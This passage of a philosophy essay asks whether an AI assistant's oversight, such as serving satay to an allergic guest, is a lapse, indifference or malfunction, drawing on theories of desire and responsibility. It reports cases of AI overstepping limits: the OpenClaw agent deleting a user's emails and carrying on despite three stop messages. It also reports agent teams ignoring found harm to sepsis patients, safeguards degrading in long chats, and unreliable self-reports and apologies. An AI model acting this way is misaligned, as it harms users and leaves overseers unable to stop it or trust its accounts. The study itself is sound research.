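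A mere lapse is a mistake made by someone who is as concerned for others as they should be. So if the assistant can't have any concern for Tom, its mistake isn't a mere lapse either, but a malfunction, like when a smoke alarm fails to go off.

Developers usually build such assistants on large language models, which are artificial neural networks whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable weights. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe two phases of training. First, developers adjust the weights until the network predicts well what comes next in existing text. Then people or other AI systems rate its responses, and developers adjust the weights further to make highly rated responses more likely. The second phase commonly uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical scores, called rewards, for what it does. The weights normally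 stay fixed when people like Ines use the finished model.

### What a model can conceive

Arpaly would first ask whether the assistant can conceive of harm to Tom. On her account, a cat that wrecks a computer is not indifferent to anyone's property, because it has no concept of property. She distinguishes failures of intelligence, in which someone can't acquire a concept, from failures of rationality, in which someone has the concepts but doesn't respond to how they are related. Someone who poisons a person only because he believes every white powder is sugar doesn't know what he is doing, which is different from not caring. An assistant with no concept of harm would be like the cat, but if it has the concept and failed to connect the sauce with Tom, indifference could still explain the failure.

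The assistant can explain at length what peanuts do to people with Tom's allergy. But a system might do this by recombining things people have written, without representing anything about peanuts or people. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models do represent the world. They collect five conditions from philosophical theories of representation. Internal states must carry information about the world, help to cause behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and come from a process of selection. They find evidence that language models meet all five.

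One of their main examples is an experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers trained probes, which are small separate programs, to classify each of the sixty-four squares as black, white or empty using only the model's internal activity. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. The model also did equally well on a quarter of the possible games, which the researchers had left out of its training. So a network trained only on text can come to represent what the text is about.

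It is harder to test whether a model represents harm than whether it represents the state of an Othello square. A probe that separates dangerous requests from safe ones might only be detecting words like "bomb". Satay is harmless to most people but dangerous to Tom, so a model that represents harm must represent that difference, and the representation must affect the choice of sauce for the menu.

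Most of the recent evidence about harm is behavioural. The philosophy news site Daily Nous (2025) quotes a welfare assessment that the AI company Anthropic published with its Claude 4 models and carried out with help from the research group Eleos AI. In several kinds of experiment, Claude tended to avoid tasks that might lead to someone getting hurt, and it favoured creative work, philosophical discussion and helping people. A system could hardly do this consistently without distinguishing harmful activities from harmless ones, though the results don't show how it does so.

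There is also a little evidence about models' internal states. In the talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Patrick Butlin (2026) cites work by Oscar Gilg on states of language models that seem to represent things as good or bad. These states affect which tasks a model chooses and whether it detects errors. But a model could represent an error as bad without representing it as harmful to anyone.

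If the theories of representation are right, all this makes it likely that current models have a usable concept of ordinary harms like Tom's. Ines can partly check this by asking the assistant whether the menu is safe for Tom. If it immediately replaces the sauce, the relevant information was available to it, much as the thought of the dog was to Alessandra.

Having the concept isn't enough for indifference. A medical encyclopedia covers allergies in detail and has no good will towards anyone, but nobody would call it callous. Only agents can be indifferent. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that reinforcement learning produces agents, while supervised learning, in which a system learns to match examples of correct outputs, does not. Both methods teach a system which outputs to produce for which inputs, but only reinforcement learning is sensitive to whether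 an output is a useful means to something. According to the lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin has since argued that chatbots tuned by reinforcement learning are also agents, although training rewards them for single responses and not for whole conversations.

An agent can pursue goals without caring about anyone, so we need to know whether the assistant has desires and whether any of them are about people like Tom.

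### Rewards in training and desires in use

On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, someone wants a thing for its own sake if representing it tends to set off the reward signals that drive learning. The theory does not restrict desires to conscious or living things, and engineers train language models using signals they call rewards. If raters reward menus that are safe for the guests, we might conclude that the trained model wants guests to be safe.

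This conclusion is premature, because the model's own representations usually play no part in producing the reward. When Alessandra sees Bathsheba jump happily out of the van, her own perception of the dog sets off the signal in her brain. When a model produces a menu in training, a rater or a separate program judges it, and the training software changes the model's weights based on that judgment. Butlin, who quotes Andy Han's remark that "models don't see reward", explains that the reward arrives after the network has finished processing its input, so it can't affect that processing.

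While Ines is planning her dinner, the model usually receives no reward. Its weights are fixed, so no representation of Tom's safety could change them, and nobody scores the menu. Past rewards explain how the model came to behave as it does, just as past conditioning might explain why someone always turns left at a certain junction. Butlin uses the junction example to illustrate a learned response that involves no evaluation.

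Someone who thinks that models have intrinsic desires could answer the first objection by counting more components as part of the system. The reward theory doesn't require all the components to be in a single brain. Some reinforcement learning systems include a "critic", which predicts future reward and whose prediction errors help train the rest of the system. During training, the network and its critic together are somewhat more like Alessandra's brain. But the finished model normally runs without the critic.

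They could answer the second objection by pointing out that desires last even when nothing is happening. While Alessandra is asleep and not thinking about the dog, she still wants Bathsheba to be well. A model with fixed weights might have a similar lasting tendency, since it would learn from rewards again if someone restarted the training. However, what it learned would depend on what the developers then chose to reward. If they rewarded menus with peanuts, it would learn to recommend peanuts. When Alessandra wakes up, by contrast, nobody has to decide what will count as a reward for her. The model's tendency therefore seems to belong to the whole training arrangement, not to the model Ines is using.

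The best answer is that models can learn without any change in their weights. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how a few examples in a prompt often help a model do better on the next one, and how models respond to corrections within a conversation. Butlin mentions algorithm distillation, a method from Laskin and colleagues that lets a network link rewards to its earlier observations and actions and then act differently. If Ines's assistant represented her guests as safe, and for that reason became more inclined to do whatever had made them safe, it would come close to having an intrinsic desire on the reward theory. It is unclear whether this happens in ordinary conversations. When Ines complains about the sauce and the assistant changes the menu, it may simply have picked up a fact about what she wants.

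Butlin also discusses AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. During a game, one of its networks evaluates possible future positions, without needing rewards, and this makes moves towards the good ones more likely. He takes such cases to show that a system may not need continuing reinforcement learning to have the evaluative states he is interested in. But Arpaly and Schroeder define desire by learning, and AlphaGo's evaluations guide its moves without producing any learning, so the example is more useful to people with a different theory of desire.

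On the reward theory, then, an ordinary language model with fixed weights probably has no intrinsic desires. This could be a reason to doubt the theory. Suppose an injury left Alessandra unable to learn anything more from rewards, but she still ran to the van whenever the dog was in danger. Most of us would say she still wanted the dog to be safe. Arpaly and Schroeder could reply, from their evidence about Parkinson's disease, that a woman with such an injury wouldn't run at all. But that is a fact about human brains, and language models keep working without an active reward system.

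Rewards may not be enough for desire either. Butlin argues, in abstracts on PhilPeople, that hunger is not a desire and that a good theory should separate desires from basic drives more sharply than Schroeder's does. If he is right, even a model with its own reward system might have only something like hunger.

Even if training did give a model intrinsic desires, they might not be moral ones. Raters can reward only what they can judge, so they reward menus that look good to them, and the model might come to desire their approval. A desire for approval is not good will, just as a desire never to turn in a friend is not. An assistant that wanted only approval would lack good will towards Tom even when it left out the peanuts.

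### Desires as patterns of behaviour

Many philosophers don't tie desire to learning. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) quote Robert Stalnaker's view that to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. They apply this view to language agents, which combine a language model with stored memories, goals and plans. In Smallville, a simulated town created by Park and colleagues, one such agent had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do and included their answers in its plans.

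The agent's goal was an English sentence in a text file. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that the agents in Smallville consider their goals when choosing which new observations to attend to. This sort of connection made Ophelia's accusation against Amina understandable. If an agent's goals affect what it notices, its failure to notice something can be evidence about its goals.

Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold, roughly, that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best way to make sense of its behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that language agents have beliefs and desires on this view too. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) argue that language models can produce names for new things, which is hard to explain if the models only pass on meanings from text that people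 wrote. Interpretationists can explain it by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to the models.

Other theories make it harder for an AI system to qualify as having desires or beliefs. On the hedonic theory, to want something is to be disposed to take pleasure when it seems to be so, and a system with no conscious experiences would therefore want nothing. Eric Schwitzgebel's account of belief includes dispositions to have experiences, so an unconscious machine would be at most a borderline believer. Those who define mental states by a scientific theory of how human minds work may deny that anything built so differently has them.

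Even on the interpretationist view, Goldstein and Levinstein doubt whether AI agents have a coherent set of desires; they may have only a patchwork of tendencies. Users set the agents' goals, each session usually starts with no memory of earlier ones, and the agents' behaviour comes from several competing sources, including their training and the latest instructions. Still, it is natural to use beliefs and desires to explain how agents that write software now break a large task into steps, test their work and change their plans when something fails.

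The least worrying of these seems to be that users set the goals. A nurse gives the dose that the doctor ordered, and she shows her concern for the patient in how she gives it and in what she would refuse to do. If the assistant has anything like moral concern, it must likewise persist from one task to another. The reluctance to contribute to harm in the Claude 4 assessment is a plausible candidate, because the experimenters found it in several settings. The patchwork is a bigger problem, because if a slight change in wording can remove the reluctance, it looks less like concern for people and more like a habit of responding to certain kinds of request.

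*Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* summarises Butlin's argument that an agent can represent its goals and still not desire anything. Butlin uses Warren Quinn's example of a man with an urge to turn on every radio he sees. The man sees no point in doing so, doesn't want to listen to anything, and has no other concerns connected with the urge. Butlin thinks a desire must figure in practical reasoning and must come from processes, such as frustration and reflection, that tend to make a person's desires fit together. The agents in Smallville fail the second requirement because their designers wrote their goals and the agents revise only their memories.

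The second test may be too strict here. If someone woke up one morning with a fully formed love of dogs and now looked after Bathsheba as Alessandra does, it would be strange to deny that she cared about Bathsheba. The radio man's urge is unlike a desire because it is isolated from everything else he wants, not because of its history. A better test is whether the assistant's tendency to protect people affects its other plans, including ones that don't seem to be about safety, such as a menu.

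The abstract of the talk *Desire homuncularism* expresses a different suspicion, that systems like AlphaGo and perhaps language models don't "really care" because they have no "skin in the game". Its proposal, which builds on Terrence Deacon's work, is that complex desires about the world must be made of simpler ones. Butlin considers a similar claim, that only living things which maintain themselves can have good and bad experiences. He replies that animals have such experiences about external matters like reproduction, and that machines could replicate the internal processes involved. The reply also works for concern, since Ines can care about Tom's safety even though it doesn't keep her alive.

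It is also unclear whether to look for concern in the model or in its instances. Goldstein and Lederman (2025), in *Claude's Right to Die?*, distinguish the model from its instances, each of which begins and normally ends with a single conversation. They argue that if anything has beliefs and desires, it is the instance. Two instances running at the same time share no information and can compete ruthlessly. Given different prompts, one may act like a thoughtful research assistant and the other like a political zealot.

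If Goldstein and Lederman are right, Tom's allergy matters only in the conversation where Ines mentioned it. An assistant that recommended satay to her in a new conversation, without access to the old one, would not have forgotten the allergy, because it never knew about it. But most of what looks like concern comes from the weights, which all instances share. Instances may therefore be like people with the same upbringing, so that how the others behave is good but imperfect evidence about any one of them.

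### Trained dispositions and Sher's idea of the self

Sher's condition doesn't require any particular desires, so it is easier for a machine to meet. The assistant had evidence that the menu was dangerous, because Ines had mentioned the allergy. If a single question would have prompted the assistant to use this evidence, then it was able to use it. It also needed to use it to plan a safe meal. The remaining requirement is that the assistant's constitutive traits caused the failure.

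A model has many stable dispositions that resemble traits. Suppose that Ines's assistant tends to give the latest instruction too much weight, and that this is why the discussion of wine led it to overlook the allergy. The tendency came from training that the model didn't choose, but Alessandra didn't choose her powers of concentration either. The tendency also shapes how the assistant handles nearly every long conversation. A purely functional version of Sher's account would count it as a constitutive trait.

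Sher's own account may not apply to an AI assistant, because he defines the self by what sustains conscious as well as rational activity. Tognazzini's summary in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also begins with "a conscious reasons-responder". If the assistant isn't conscious, its dispositions sustain no conscious patterns, so none of them belongs to a self in Sher's sense. Sher holds that people can be responsible for failures they were never conscious of, but he is still describing conscious people.

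The word "conscious" seems to add nothing to this part of the theory. Sher derives his standard from the idea that moral demands "address us precisely in our capacity as reason-responders". Someone could keep that idea without requiring consciousness, so that any system that reliably responds to reasons has constitutive traits. On this amended view, the assistant's mistake would be its own in the same sense that Alessandra's is hers. But the view would still have the problem with the chess player, whose mistake is also her own but gives her nothing to feel guilty about. Consciousness might matter here, because guilt is a feeling.

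### Abilities and secure competence

Clarke would judge the assistant by its abilities, not by whether it cares about anyone. Language models draw conclusions from evidence and revise plans that fail, so they behave as if they had rational abilities. But Clarke requires a fault of will for blame, and a system without beliefs and intentions can't have one. So whether he could blame a model still depends on whether it has a psychology.

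It is easier to find out what a model can do than what a person can do, because researchers can run Ines's conversation a thousand times but can't put Alessandra through the same afternoon again. A model's output normally varies randomly from run to run. If the menu was safe in 990 runs, the assistant was evidently able to take the allergy into account, and the mistake was substandard for it. If the menu was safe in only 300, the task was probably beyond its reliable abilities. The standard must come from the model's own record, not from what people find easy, because a task that is easy for people may be hard for a model, and vice versa.

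Even a mistake that occurs in ten runs out of a thousand might be due to an unlucky random draw, which looks like a clear example of a glitch. But Clarke thinks that Marie could have judged the bridge correctly even if her misjudgment was a glitch, and he would have to say the same about the assistant and the menu.

Raz's idea of a domain of secure competence applies only partly to a model. The assistant may plan meals around an allergy so reliably that it doesn't need to estimate its chances of success. But Raz thinks we have reason to accept our failures as our own because our abilities are part of our sense of who we are, and there is no good evidence that this is true of a model. So the assistant may lack that reason to take responsibility even when its mistake falls within its competence.

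Neither philosopher's view settles whether a machine can be blameworthy. Clarke's condition for blame is explicitly about morally responsible agents. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, applies a more general test from Christian List and Philip Pettit, who say that we can hold an agent responsible if and only if:

1. it faces a choice that matters normatively, between something good and something bad, or right and wrong;
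2. it has the understanding and the evidence to judge the options; and
3. it has the control it needs to choose between them.

Dai accepts that a language model might meet the first two conditions, but doubts that it has the relevant control over many kinds of harm. This doubt is persuasive for harms that depend on what other people later do with a text. It is less persuasive for the menu, since the assistant could have written a different one, and even less so for agents that act directly on files and websites. If models are exempt from blame, a general lack of control is probably not the reason.

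### Keshet's argument

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, gives a more general reason for exempting them:

1. Moral responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency, in which actions express commitments that the agent can answer for, endorse or disown.
2. Such agency requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own.
3. It constitutes the kind of free will that matters for responsibility.
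4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the capacity to regard their actions as their own.
5. So language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Intentionality is the property of being about something. Ines's thought that there is a dog in the yard is about the dog, and it means something to her. A thermometer reading is also about something, but only because people interpret it. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned rather than made a mistake. Keshet thinks a language model's outputs, like thermometer readings, are about things only because people interpret them.

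The title refers to how a model generates text. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software then typically draws one at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Keshet argues that this variation is not choice, because randomness doesn't make anyone the author of an action. This also applies to models that write out their reasoning first, since they generate the reasoning in the same way and don't recognise reasons as reasons.

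Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or a desire because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. Keshet replies that "functional equivalence at the level of input–output behavior" doesn't make a system's states meaningful for it. But most functionalists also care about what happens between input and output, which researchers used the Othello probes to examine. Describing the model as a statistical mechanism doesn't help Keshet's case either. A physiologist could describe Ines's decision to invite Tom as a series of cells firing, and Ines would still have decided to invite him. To show that a model doesn't respond to reasons, Keshet would need to show that nothing in the mechanism plays the relevant role, and the description alone can't show that.

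Keshet's account of training also omits reinforcement learning. It covers only the prediction of existing text and states that sampling plays no part in training. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses and is rewarded according to their quality. Training can therefore select for outputs that serve a purpose, which was Butlin's reason for calling such systems agents, although this doesn't make sampling a form of choosing.

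The claim about commitments holds up better. Keshet points out that a model may assert in one context that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two. If each conversation has its own instance, some of these contradictions are like disagreements between different people. But an instance that soon ceases to exist can't easily keep a promise or make amends to Tom. Another of Butlin's abstracts on PhilPeople, for a paper on whether AI systems can make assertions, suggests a related requirement, that a system can assert something only if those it deals with can sanction it. Ines can close the conversation, but it is doubtful that this would sanction anyone.

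Alessandra's forgetting didn't express a commitment either. If the first premise limits responsibility to what expresses an agent's commitments, then every mere lapse is blameless, and Clarke is wrong about people regardless of what is true of machines. Keshet can avoid this by requiring only that the agent be capable of commitments in general. The argument would then exempt agents that lack this capacity and leave open which human lapses have an excuse.

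How much the argument establishes about the assistant depends on which part of the fourth premise is true. If the assistant's internal states are about Tom only because we interpret them that way, then it neither forgot him nor failed to care about him, and the menu was a malfunction. If the assistant does represent Tom's allergy but can't regard its actions as its own, the argument rules out only blame. The mistake could still have happened because the assistant's tendency to protect people was weak, or because a strong tendency failed.

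This second possibility seems the most plausible for current models. There is good evidence that they represent the world, and describing a failure as a mere lapse or a lack of concern requires only internal states that function roughly like concern and memory. Guilt would probably be fitting only if the assistant also felt something, or could at least acknowledge a fault and carry that acknowledgement forward. Keshet leaves responsibility with the people and institutions behind such systems, and it can stay there whichever description is correct.

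The table sets out what each position implies about an assistant like Ines's, with fixed weights and no established consciousness.

| Position | What the system needs | Description of its mistake | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arpaly and Schroeder, with the reward theory | A concept of harm and intrinsic desires | Probably neither a mere lapse nor indifference | No |
| Quality-of-will view, with desires as dispositions | A concept of harm and lasting tendencies to protect people | Either, depending on those tendencies | Only for indifference, and only if it is a responsible agent |
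| Sher | Evidence it could have used, and constitutive traits | A lapse of its own only if it is conscious, unless he drops that requirement | Only if it is conscious |
| Clarke | Beliefs, intentions and reliable rational abilities | A failure to use an ability | Only if it is a responsible agent |
| Keshet | Intrinsic intentionality and actions it can regard as its own | A malfunction | No |
| Functional description with an exemption | States that do roughly the work of concern and memory | Either, depending on the cause | No |

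## Which kind of failure AI oversights resemble

Ines's assistant may have put satay on the menu because its tendency to protect people was weak, or because that tendency was strong but failed on this occasion. AI researchers have long drawn a similar distinction. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Paul Christiano (2018) called an AI system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability, so an aligned assistant can still misunderstand an instruction or "fail to recognize that an action has a particular bad side effect". Teaching it more would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

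Tom's allergic reaction could be a side effect of this kind. But Christiano's definition is about the operator, whereas moral concern extends to everyone an action affects. So an assistant could be perfectly aligned with Ines and have no good will towards Tom.

Christiano also admitted that it is unclear how to apply a word like "motive" to an AI system. He thought it would be a mistake to equate a system's motives with the goal its training optimised for. Evolution optimised humans for reproduction, but that doesn't mean each of us aims to reproduce.

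### Systematic and inconsistent errors

One can avoid the question of motives by running a system on the same task many times and seeing whether it always goes wrong in the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did this with Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all models from 2025. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

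Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. It ranges from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its answers vary but are right on average.

Suppose Ines's assistant produces a safe menu in 700 of 1,000 runs, and we score a safe menu as 1 and a dangerous one as 0. The average score is 0.7, which is 0.3 below a perfect score, so bias squared is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which brings the total error to 0.30. Error-incoherence is therefore 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.7. For a single yes-or-no outcome scored this way, error-incoherence always equals the success rate.

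Hägele and colleagues tested models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They usually took at least 30 samples per question. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from inconsistency. This was partly because hard questions take longer, but it also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second result was less clear. The researchers conclude that advanced systems' failures at complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

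We can't tell whether an error is a lapse or shows a lack of concern just from how consistently a system makes it. Hugh misses 30 per cent of the messages he doesn't profit from. His errors are mostly inconsistent (his error-incoherence on any one of those messages is 0.7), yet he makes so many because he cares too little. Weak concern can make misses more frequent without making them regular. Conversely, a system that can't read handwriting will miss every handwritten warning, however strong its tendency to protect people. To find out why a system missed a harm, we need to know what else it misses.

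If developers reward the wrong thing, even a model that learns perfectly what they reward will go wrong. Hägele and colleagues note that this kind of systematic error would appear as bias, but their experiments were not about it, and they don't think it affected their tasks much. It could easily affect whether a model notices harm, because developers mostly reward models for doing the task in front of them. A model might learn to treat everything outside the task as irrelevant, even when someone could get hurt. This trained narrowness is a third possible explanation of an oversight. Similarly, a plumber who has learned to comment only on the pipes may walk past a frayed cable without being forgetful or especially callous.

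### An instruction that dropped out

A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent's record of a task gets too long, the software may replace earlier parts with a summary, which engineers call compaction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, described giving an AI agent called OpenClaw access to her email. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". According to her post, which Simon Willison's weblog reproduces, this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so big that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction.

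Accounts differ on how much damage the agent did. Particle.news' article is titled *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only a reported attempt to delete emails. Both say Yue had to use the computer the agent was running on to stop it.

The success with the test inbox favours the lapse reading, since it suggests that the agent followed the instruction when it had it. But Alessandra still had the dog in her memory, whereas the agent may have no longer had the instruction after compaction. By Sher's standard, people do not fall short by failing to use evidence they no longer have. The compaction is a better candidate for a lapse. In many agents the model writes the summary, and if that happened here, it left out the sentence that mattered most to Yue. A secretary who left out "don't send until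 I've signed" when copying her notes would have made a familiar kind of mistake.

The agent's later behavior fits the lapse reading less well. Between 6:01 and 6:03 that evening, Yue sent three messages telling it to stop, the last in capitals. The screenshots Willison describes show it carrying on, with a comment in its commands about looping until everything old was gone. Losing the first instruction doesn't explain ignoring three new ones. The agent may never have received them, because some agents read new messages only after finishing a run of commands, and its logs would show whether that happened. But a careful assistant would hesitate before deleting someone's mail in bulk even without any instruction, and the agent's failure to do so is the best evidence here for a lack of concern.

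On the third reading, the agent was doing its job. If compaction left only the aim of clearing out old mail, the agent pursued that aim very thoroughly. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that someone suggested to Yue that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive. She replied that she had deleted all of those she could find, but might have missed something. Rerunning the task with her original instruction restored, and then with any leftover instruction removed, would reveal more about the cause than the screenshots do.

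### Safeguards that weaken over a long conversation

In August 2025, after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI described a different kind of failure. *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work better in short exchanges than in long ones, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For instance, a person who mentions suicide early in a chat may get a helpline number, as intended, but much later in the same chat the model could say something the safeguards are meant to prevent. The statement doesn't give the frequency of such failures.

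Here the crucial message may still be in the model's working text, so this case is closer to Alessandra's than Yue's is. The model responds well at first, which suggests it can recognise the danger. You would blame exhaustion if a friend missed something you said after sitting up with you for six hours, but a model doesn't get tired. Its weights are the same at the three-hundredth message as at the first. Only the text has changed, and it now contains hours of other material that can distract the model from one early warning.

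Someone who favours the lack-of-concern reading could say that a model's tendency to protect people from suicide can't have been very strong if a long conversation wears it down. We might say the same of a friend who gave good advice early in the evening but went along with anything by midnight. The friend would at least have the excuse that it is painful to keep refusing someone in distress, whereas there is no good evidence that models experience anything comparable when they refuse.

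Trained narrowness would take a slightly different form here. If most of the training conversations were short, the model may have learned to protect people only in short conversations. To choose between these explanations, we would need to know what else the model forgets as a conversation gets longer. If by the three-hundredth message it has also forgotten that the user is a vegetarian and wants short answers, the failure looks like poor memory. If it remembers that the user is a vegetarian but forgets the suicide risk, poor memory can't be the whole explanation. The statement doesn't include this comparison.

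OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 per cent. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes further changes, meant to help with risks that emerge gradually. These improvements are compatible with all three readings, since training could have strengthened the model's disposition to protect people or just taught it more signs of distress.

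### Hazards that a probe can detect

Someone who sees a danger and says nothing is usually worse than someone who misses it. Researchers can look for something like this in a model by comparing its answers with its internal activity. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave models 400 patient messages and case notes and asked whether each contained a clinical hazard that required action. Physicians had judged that 144 did. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, flagged 65 of the 144, or 45 per cent.

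The researchers then trained probes on the model's internal activity. The best probe scored a randomly chosen hazardous case above a randomly chosen harmless one 98.2 per cent of the time, a measure called AUROC. They conclude that the model has nearly perfect knowledge of the hazards but often fails to act on it.

The gap is smaller than it looks from these numbers. The 45 per cent came from searching the answers for phrases like "call your doctor", which missed answers that gave the same advice in other words. A better search raised the figure to 73 per cent. The probe's ranking score also measures something different from this percentage, so we cannot tell from a good score how many hazards the probe would catch at the model's own rate of false alarms.

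The test cases are a further problem, because physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous ones, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that only recognised which cases a physician had written would score about 83 per cent. The actual probe did much better, so it was also detecting something else, but that may have been alarming vocabulary. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) found that internal readings largely independent of a model's refusals detected harmful requests no better than classifiers given only the text.

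There is also reason to doubt that Qwen used the information the probe found. When Basu and colleagues amplified internal features associated with hazards, they corrected none of the 79 misses. Their most successful method corrected 19 of the misses but spoiled 4 of the 65 correct answers. On the theories of representation that Goldstein and Levinstein collect, an internal state must help cause behaviour to count as a representation. Information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use is not much like knowledge.

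So the experiment gives little support to the idea that the model saw the hazards and didn't care. Narrowness can't explain the misses either, because finding hazards was the task. The failures look more like Marie's misjudgment of the bridge, where she had the evidence available but didn't reach the right conclusion. The model is also so small that some of the hazards may have been beyond its ability to find.

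*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which studies behaviour alone, reports a similar gap in agents that use software tools. An agent may know in general that something is risky but fail to spot it in a particular case, or spot it in a record of actions but still act unsafely itself. Adding safety guidelines to the prompt raised the proportion of tests in which Claude 3.5 acted safely from 18.3 to 55.2 per cent, and GPT-4's from 18.6 to 49.1 per cent. The guidelines therefore prevented roughly two fifths of the failures. Both models are now old, but the result is relevant to Amaya's view that the mark of a performance mistake is that a reminder would have prevented it.

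But a reminder can work for other reasons. Guidelines are also instructions, so they would help a model that avoids harm only when doing so is part of its task, just as a callous employee behaves better after the boss mentions safety.

### Teams that check less

An agent may be less careful in a team than alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked a single agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to decide how far to sacrifice one goal for the other.

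With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 1 and 5 points for two less capable models. Another Claude model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, discovered harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often. In a statistical analysis across the models, the three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the single agent's advantage. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gaps ranged from 3 to 17 points, and the three behaviours did not explain them as well.

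Missing more sepsis cases also saved money, so a low score could reflect a choice. But a team that never tested its program on real cases did not knowingly choose to miss anyone. A programmer who wrote one part and never saw the whole had little evidence that patients would die, and by Sher's standard may not have fallen short. This supports reading the team's failure as something like a lapse, even if no single agent had one. But some agents found the harm and then ignored it, explained it away or left it to others, which in a person would normally be a sign of indifference.

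Trained narrowness explains both groups quite well. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that it can be sensible for an agent to stay within its assigned part, since one that took the initiative wherever it liked could also be dangerous. Trained narrowness also fits the remedy that worked most reliably, in which the manager wrote a document setting out what the whole system had to do to be safe and put one programmer in charge of safety, with permission to change any file. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible. It would be surprising for a new job description to make so much difference if the agents had no tendency to protect patients.

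But it wouldn't be very surprising, since people who don't care about patients also look after them when that is their job. Arpaly and Schroeder would ask whether the agents wanted the patients to live for its own sake, and a tendency that depends on an assignment looks more like wanting to do the job. Narrowness may therefore explain a lack of concern, but it doesn't show that the agents cared enough. Srinivasan and colleagues' results do count against the idea that the agents were unable to notice the harm, since the same models noticed it much more often when they worked alone.

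### What an apology is worth

Particle.news also reports that Yue's screenshots show the agent admitting it had violated her instructions and apologising. When Amina apologised for forgetting the email, Ophelia could reasonably take her distress as some evidence that she cared, but the agent's apology is much weaker evidence that it cared.

One reason is that developers train assistants to respond politely to complaints, and an apology is a polite response whatever caused the mistake. Yue had also told the agent what it had done wrong before it apologised, so it could have written a convincing account of breaking her rule from her complaint alone, without any access to what had happened during the deletion. One could test this by accusing an agent of something it hadn't done. If it apologised just as readily, the apology would not be evidence.

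Some experimental evidence also suggests that models can misjudge their own behaviour. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) studies models that had learned harmful behaviour through further training. In a preliminary analysis, the internal direction that tracked harmful behaviour was nearly independent of the one that tracked the model's assessment of itself. The models also tended to overestimate the harmfulness of their mildest responses and underestimate that of their worst. Ordinary assistants might assess themselves more accurately, but a model's account of its motives needs support from its behaviour.

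### A test with matched cues

The best way to tell a lapse from a lack of concern would be to compare how often a model misses harms to outsiders with how often it misses equally faint cues that matter to its task. Gail made a similar comparison for Amina when she pointed to the lost cheques.

Suppose a user asks an agent to read a long series of emails about repainting a stairwell and then to book the painters. Each of the following facts appears once, in a single sentence somewhere in the middle:

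- The wall by the door will be too damp to paint until Friday.
- The user has paid last month's electricity bill twice.
- The neighbour on the ground floor was in hospital for a week after the last repainting, because of the fumes.

The first fact matters to the task, the second only to the user's finances, and the third to an outsider whom the task could harm. The table gives invented rates at which three kinds of agent might miss each fact.

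| Fact | Forgetful agent | Narrow agent | Agent indifferent to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damp wall | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| Double payment | 30% | 30% | 5% |
| Neighbour's illness | 30% | 30% | 30% |

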